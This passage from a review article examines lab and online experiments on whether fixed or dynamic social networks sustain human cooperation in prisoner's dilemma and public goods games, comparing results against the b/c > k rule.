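| Triangles don't affect the death-birth threshold | Fails, because triangles lower it |
| Hubs strongly promote cooperation when payoffs are totals | Holds best when each person has a fixed amount to give, and less well when each group charges the full cost |
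| A cooperator can refuse one free-rider without hurting its other partners | Fails unless players can fine or exclude individuals |

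## Do networks protect cooperation when people play?

Whether a network helps cooperators in a model depends heavily on the update rule the modeller chooses, but people follow their own rules. Experimenters have put thousands of people on artificial networks and paid them according to their results. Most fixed networks made little difference to cooperation, but a few kept it stable, and researchers disagree about why.

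### Prisoner's dilemmas on fixed networks

Traulsen and colleagues (2010) had 400 people play in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice with wrapped edges, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds. In the other ten, everyone moved to a random position after each round. Each player chose one action for all four neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Cooperation fell whether or not neighbours stayed the same, with no significant difference between the two conditions, and the median player earned about €15 in both.

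A lattice of 16 players leaves little room for clusters of cooperators. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues therefore put 169 students in Madrid on a 13-by-13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. In Nowak and May's model, these payoffs correspond to T = 1.43, where large clusters of cooperators expand. When they simulated the follow-the-best rule on their own lattice, cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100%.

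The students' cooperation fell from above 50% to a low level within about 25 rounds. They then played 60 rounds with shuffled neighbours, cooperating about 20% of the time, and 58 rounds with a new set of fixed neighbours. In those 58 rounds, cooperation started at 32% and soon fell to about the same level as with shuffled neighbours.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs with 1,229 pupils from 42 Spanish schools. They placed 625 on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network with hubs, where players had between two and 16 neighbours. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along nearly identical curves, although models had suggested that hubs would greatly increase cooperation.

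In both Spanish experiments, the shuffled rounds came after the fixed ones, when players had already become less cooperative. Traulsen's separate groups therefore give a better comparison of fixed and shuffled neighbours. The comparison between the lattice and the network with hubs doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters randomly assigned pupils to one or the other.

The cooperation that survived also cost players little. Under the Spanish payoffs, a cooperator gives up 3 cents for each neighbour who cooperates and nothing for each who defects. If a fifth of a player's eight neighbours cooperate, cooperating costs about 5 cents a round. In a donation game, the cost doesn't depend on how many neighbours cooperate.

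### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments had used payoffs under which theory predicts that cooperation will fail even on a network. They tested the rule that selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours.

In the laboratory, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds on rings of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed rings, with no significant decline, but fell when the experimenters reshuffled the players every round. Over the second half of the game, the difference was significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.039).

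A larger online experiment placed 1,163 players on rings of about 24 for 15 rounds. It combined b/c values of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four or six neighbours (k). Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game where b/c was larger than k and kept falling elsewhere. Cooperators also formed clusters where b/c was larger than k, and defectors there no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

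Rand and colleagues compare games with other payoffs using a generalised ratio, (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The ratio equals b/c in a donation game and 17/3, or 5.67, for the Spanish payoffs.

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
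|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | fell |
| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 5.67 | 8 | fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | fell to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 6 | 2 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | levelled off where b/c > k |

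Small populations need even higher ratios. Under death-birth updating, the exact threshold is 7 for Traulsen's 16-player lattices, so the ratio of 3 used there was far too low. For a ring of eight players with two neighbours each, the threshold is 3, well below the ratio of 6 used at Yale.

The main exception is the pupils in Aragón, whose cooperation fell even though their ratio was high enough. Rand and colleagues object that the experimenters ran each network only once and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. These are fair points, but cooperation fell in the same way on two separate networks of over 600 people, and I doubt that was chance.

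People on the rings may also have been responding to the temptation to defect rather than to the number of neighbours. When a player's neighbours all cooperate, defecting for one round raises the player's earnings by a fifth if b/c is 6 but doubles them if b/c is 2. After adjusting for b/c, Rand and colleagues still found more cooperation in the final round where b/c exceeded k, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

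### Do people copy successful neighbours?

The b/c rule comes from a model in which strategies spread because they earn more. If people copied strategies for this reason, their actions should often match those of their best-paid neighbour. In Grujić and colleagues' 2010 experiment they matched more than 70% of the time, but the researchers found about as many matches after randomly rearranging the players in their data, since many matches happen by chance when there are only two actions. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody claimed to have copied the best-paid neighbour.

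In Traulsen's data, players copied their neighbours slightly more often than chance would produce, and they were more likely to switch when the other action had earned a neighbour much more. But they also switched quite often when all four neighbours were already acting as they were, which breaks up clusters. When Grujić and colleagues simulated update rules fitted to these data, the lattice gave cooperation no advantage, even in much larger populations.

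A pattern called moody conditional cooperation describes the players better. Someone who has just cooperated is more likely to do so again if many neighbours cooperated, but someone who has just defected is unlikely to cooperate however many neighbours did. In Nowak and May's model, a cluster of cooperators grows when defectors on its border switch. These defectors see more cooperation than other defectors do, but among real people that hardly makes them more likely to cooperate.

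Rand and colleagues suggest that cooperation may have been stable on the rings because people cooperate as long as it doesn't leave them with a loss. When b/c is larger than k, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. This explanation fits the rings but not the Spanish experiments, where cooperation fell even though a cooperator could never make a loss.

People may instead repeat whatever has worked for them. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulates players who learn this way. When each player had two neighbours, fixed networks helped cooperation at b/c = 6 but not at b/c = 2, much as in the experiments. A player who knew nothing about how the game affected others could therefore help produce the stability seen at Yale.

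Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, explain cooperation on networks by reciprocity and foresight. Their cooperators stop playing for a while with a neighbour who exploits them, and every player chooses the strategy it expects to give the higher payoff over the next few rounds. Cooperation then takes over if b/c is above a threshold that rises with the number of links. If players look only one round ahead, they defect. Something like the b/c rule can therefore arise without copying. The model doesn't exactly describe the ring experiments, though, because participants there could not stop playing with just one of their neighbours.

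The shuffled controls can't separate these explanations, because moving everyone to a new position both breaks up clusters and prevents people from rewarding or punishing the same partners. The clusters on the rings don't separate them either, since neighbours who reciprocate will become more alike even if they never look at each other's earnings.

### How far one player's influence spreads

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tested whether the wider shape of a network matters when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Their 24 players each had five neighbours and could contribute up to 10 points per round for ten rounds. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random network in which few of a player's neighbours knew each other.

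Contributions declined in much the same way on all of these networks. A contribution in this game benefited only the contributor and its direct neighbours, whereas the overlapping groups in the previous section spread the benefit further. Rand and colleagues put the game's effective b/c at 2.67, well below the five neighbours, so the rule would not have predicted stable cooperation on any of the networks.

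The researchers then planted four computer players that contributed either everything or nothing in every round. Without telling the humans, they placed these players so that nearly every human had exactly one as a neighbour. Planted contributors raised other players' contributions and planted free-riders lowered them. Links between a planted player's neighbours made them behave more alike, but this strengthened the influence of free-riders as well as contributors, so clustered networks did no better overall.

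In another 20 games, the researchers placed four planted contributors in two pairs, so that some people were two links away from them. Those people contributed slightly less than people in the same positions did in games without planted players. Players next to two planted contributors gave more than those next to none but less than those next to one, perhaps because so much generosity made free-riding more tempting.

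A rough calculation shows why influence might fade so quickly. Suppose each player has five neighbours and raises their contribution by half of any rise in those neighbours' average. A planted player who gives 10 instead of 5 raises the average a direct neighbour sees by 1, so that neighbour gives 0.5 more. Someone linked to that neighbour then sees an average 0.1 higher and gives 0.05 more. Such a small effect could easily go undetected in twenty games, and it would hardly matter over ten rounds.

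*Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* contrasts this with a study by Fowler and Christakis, in which nobody met the same partner twice and influence did spread beyond direct contacts. Suri and Watts used only planted contributors to test for influence two links away, so their experiment doesn't show whether free-riding spreads further than generosity.

Some evidence suggests that free-riding is more contagious between direct neighbours. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) analysed a game in which people in groups of about 20 could pay 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Players saw what their neighbours did but not what they earned.

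On fixed networks, both cooperation and defection spread between neighbours, but the effect was stronger for defection. By the study's estimates, having only cooperating neighbours, rather than no cooperating neighbours, roughly doubled the odds that a defector would start to cooperate and cut the odds that a cooperator would start to defect to about a tenth. In earlier experiments that showed neighbours' earnings, defection spread and cooperation did not. Jordan and colleagues suggest that seeing defectors earn more may have discouraged people from switching to cooperation. If so, showing players what others earn could undermine cooperation on a network, even though the copying theory assumes that players have this information.

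### Choosing partners and treating them differently

Jordan and colleagues used data from *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011). In some groups, players could make or break links between rounds. Cooperation declined on the fixed networks and on those where 10% of pairs could change their link each round, but it stayed high where 30% could. People mostly broke links with defectors and made links with cooperators.

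Defection still spread between neighbours in the fast-changing networks, but in the first few rounds defectors often switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours were doing. Jordan and colleagues think these defectors wanted to attract new partners. From about the fifth round, once players were forming few new links, defectors responded to how cooperative their neighbours were.

Information about possible partners also helps cooperation. According to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015), Gallo and Yan had 364 people form their own links and then decide whether to contribute. Cooperation almost doubled when players could see everyone's past actions instead of only their neighbours'. When they could also see all the links, the most cooperative players formed their own community and cut off the others.

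Changing partners may not promote cooperation equally well in everyone. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) used a standard questionnaire to classify 360 people as prosocial or egoistic, on average 26 days before the game. The participants played 12 rounds in networks of 12, starting with three partners each, and could treat each partner differently. Two cooperators earned 4 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When only one partner cooperated, the defector earned 7 points and the cooperator lost 1.

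Each group played once with fixed partners and once with the option to drop a partner after each round and get a random new one. Players dropped 41% of partners who defected and 15% of those who cooperated. Among prosocial players in networks of other prosocial players, being able to drop partners multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.7. Among egoists in networks of egoists, the estimate was 1.9 but was not statistically significant.

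Melamed and colleagues conclude that networks that change promote cooperation only among prosocial people. The estimates don't quite support this, because the effect on egoists is also positive and not much smaller. It is safer to conclude that egoists respond less, if at all. Players in this game also learned nothing about a new partner's past, so an egoist had less to gain from a good record than in Gallo and Yan's game.

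People can also hold free-riders to account without leaving them, if they can treat each neighbour differently. In *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency*, Jia, Romić and colleagues (2023) had 735 students in China play 50 rounds with donation-game payoffs (b = 6, c = 2) on seven-by-seven lattices, where everyone had four neighbours. When players had to choose one action for all four, cooperation began at about 40% and declined. When they could choose separately for each neighbour, it began at 73% and averaged about 81%.

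With b/c = 3 and four neighbours, the b/c rule correctly predicts the decline in the first case, but it doesn't apply to the second, where each link is a separate repeated game between two people. A defector gains 2 points once and, if the partner stops cooperating for good, loses 4 in every later round. Even a selfish player should cooperate with such a partner if the chance of another round is above one in three. Under the one-action rule, a player who defects to punish one free-rider also withholds 6 points from each of three cooperators. The high cooperation in this experiment seems to come from letting players punish a free-rider without hurting cooperators, not from the lattice.

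Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020), in *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, found something similar in the public goods game with overlapping groups. Their 596 students played 50 rounds on a lattice, a random network where each player had four neighbours, or a network where half the players had three neighbours and half had five. The factor r was 4. Participation was around 50% when contributors had to divide five units equally among their groups. When they could divide the units as they liked, participation started above 80% and declined slowly. The type of network made little difference to participation.

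The experiment is not a strong test of whether the network itself helps cooperation. It had no shuffled groups, and theory predicts almost no effect in either direction because the death-birth threshold for this game on a lattice of 49 players is r = 4.01.

The jump in the first round is harder to explain than the one in the prisoner's dilemma. In groups of five, a contributor gets back 0.8 of every unit, whichever group receives it, so being able to choose the group doesn't reduce the loss from giving. Players may have expected to use their choice later to reward generous groups, or they may have liked having a choice.

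### What the free-riders in these experiments knew

Most of these experiments checked that players understood the rules, but hardly any measured why they defected:

| Experiment | Check before the game | Evidence about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | none mentioned in the 2012 reanalysis | none |
| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | tutorial with questions | open questions afterwards about how players decided |
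| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | tutorial with questions | short questionnaire afterwards |
| Suri and Watts | quiz that players had to pass | none |
| Jordan and colleagues | none mentioned | none |
| Rand and colleagues (2014) | practice round; no quiz mentioned in the main article | none |
| Melamed and colleagues | none mentioned in the main article | prosocial or egoistic preferences, measured in advance |
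| Shi and colleagues | test, with another attempt after rereading | none |
| Jia and colleagues | questionnaire on the instructions | none |

The tutorial in Aragón told pupils that defecting against a cooperator would earn them 10 and leave the neighbour with nothing, and that mutual cooperation would earn both more than mutual defection. Pupils who took this in knew what defecting would do to their neighbours. They could still have been ignorant of the later loss, because the tutorial did not explain how neighbours might respond.

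In Suri and Watts's experiments, people who had played as many as 40 games contributed about as much as newcomers. If people contributed mainly because they didn't know that giving cost them money, experience should have reduced their contributions, so this is some evidence against that explanation. However, those who kept coming back may have been unusually cooperative.

Shi and colleagues argue that their players were calculating, not confused, because they gave more to groups that had paid them more in the previous round. But on the two networks where everyone had four neighbours, every group returned 0.8 per unit contributed, so moving contributions to a group with a high payout did not by itself earn a player any more. The same contributions could therefore come from players who understood the game and wanted to reward cooperative neighbours, or from players who misunderstood it and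 were looking for a better return.

Melamed and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of free-rider, since they measured the egocentric motive before anyone played. They did not measure knowledge, so a defector they classed as an egoist might also have misunderstood the game. Kirchkamp and Nagel ran an experiment in which no player was told the payoffs. Rand and colleagues report that cooperation was not stable in that experiment, even with b/c = 5 and four neighbours. They suspect that players tried out actions to discover the payoffs, and that this broke up the clusters. Ignorance may weaken a network's protection even if nobody is selfish, but this is a guess because the experiment had no comparison group that knew the payoffs.

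### Experiments that would decide

Network structure alone clearly helped cooperation only on rings where players had few neighbours and could give a large benefit. Elsewhere, cooperation stayed high when people could leave free-riders or refuse to cooperate with them individually. The main disagreement is whether the rings worked because successful cooperators spread, as network reciprocity requires, or because people with only two regular partners find it easy to reciprocate.

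An experiment could compare rings with isolated groups of three at b/c = 6. Each player would have two fixed neighbours in both, but only on the rings would those neighbours be linked to other players. On some rings, the experimenters would hide what neighbours earned. Players could not work this out, because a neighbour's earnings also depend on someone further along the ring.

| Setting | If people copy better-paid neighbours | If people reciprocate |
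|---|---|---|
| Ring, earnings visible | cooperation lasts | cooperation lasts |
| Ring, earnings hidden | cooperation falls | cooperation lasts |
| Isolated groups of three | cooperation falls | cooperation lasts |

Copying fails to sustain cooperation in an isolated group because a defector always earns more than the cooperators in the same group. If cooperation lasted equally well in all three settings, the wider network would have no effect on it.

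None of the experiments above planted a free-rider in a network where cooperation was otherwise stable, which would be the most direct test of whether cooperation survives free-riders. The theories make very different predictions for a ring of eight with b = 6 and c = 1. If people copy their best-paid neighbour, the free-rider first earns 12 from its two neighbours, and both copy it. It then earns nothing and its neighbours earn 6 each. Free-riding spreads no further, because the cooperators beside them can see another cooperator earning 10 and keep cooperating. If people instead match the average of their neighbours, cooperation halves about every nine rounds and is almost gone by round 50.
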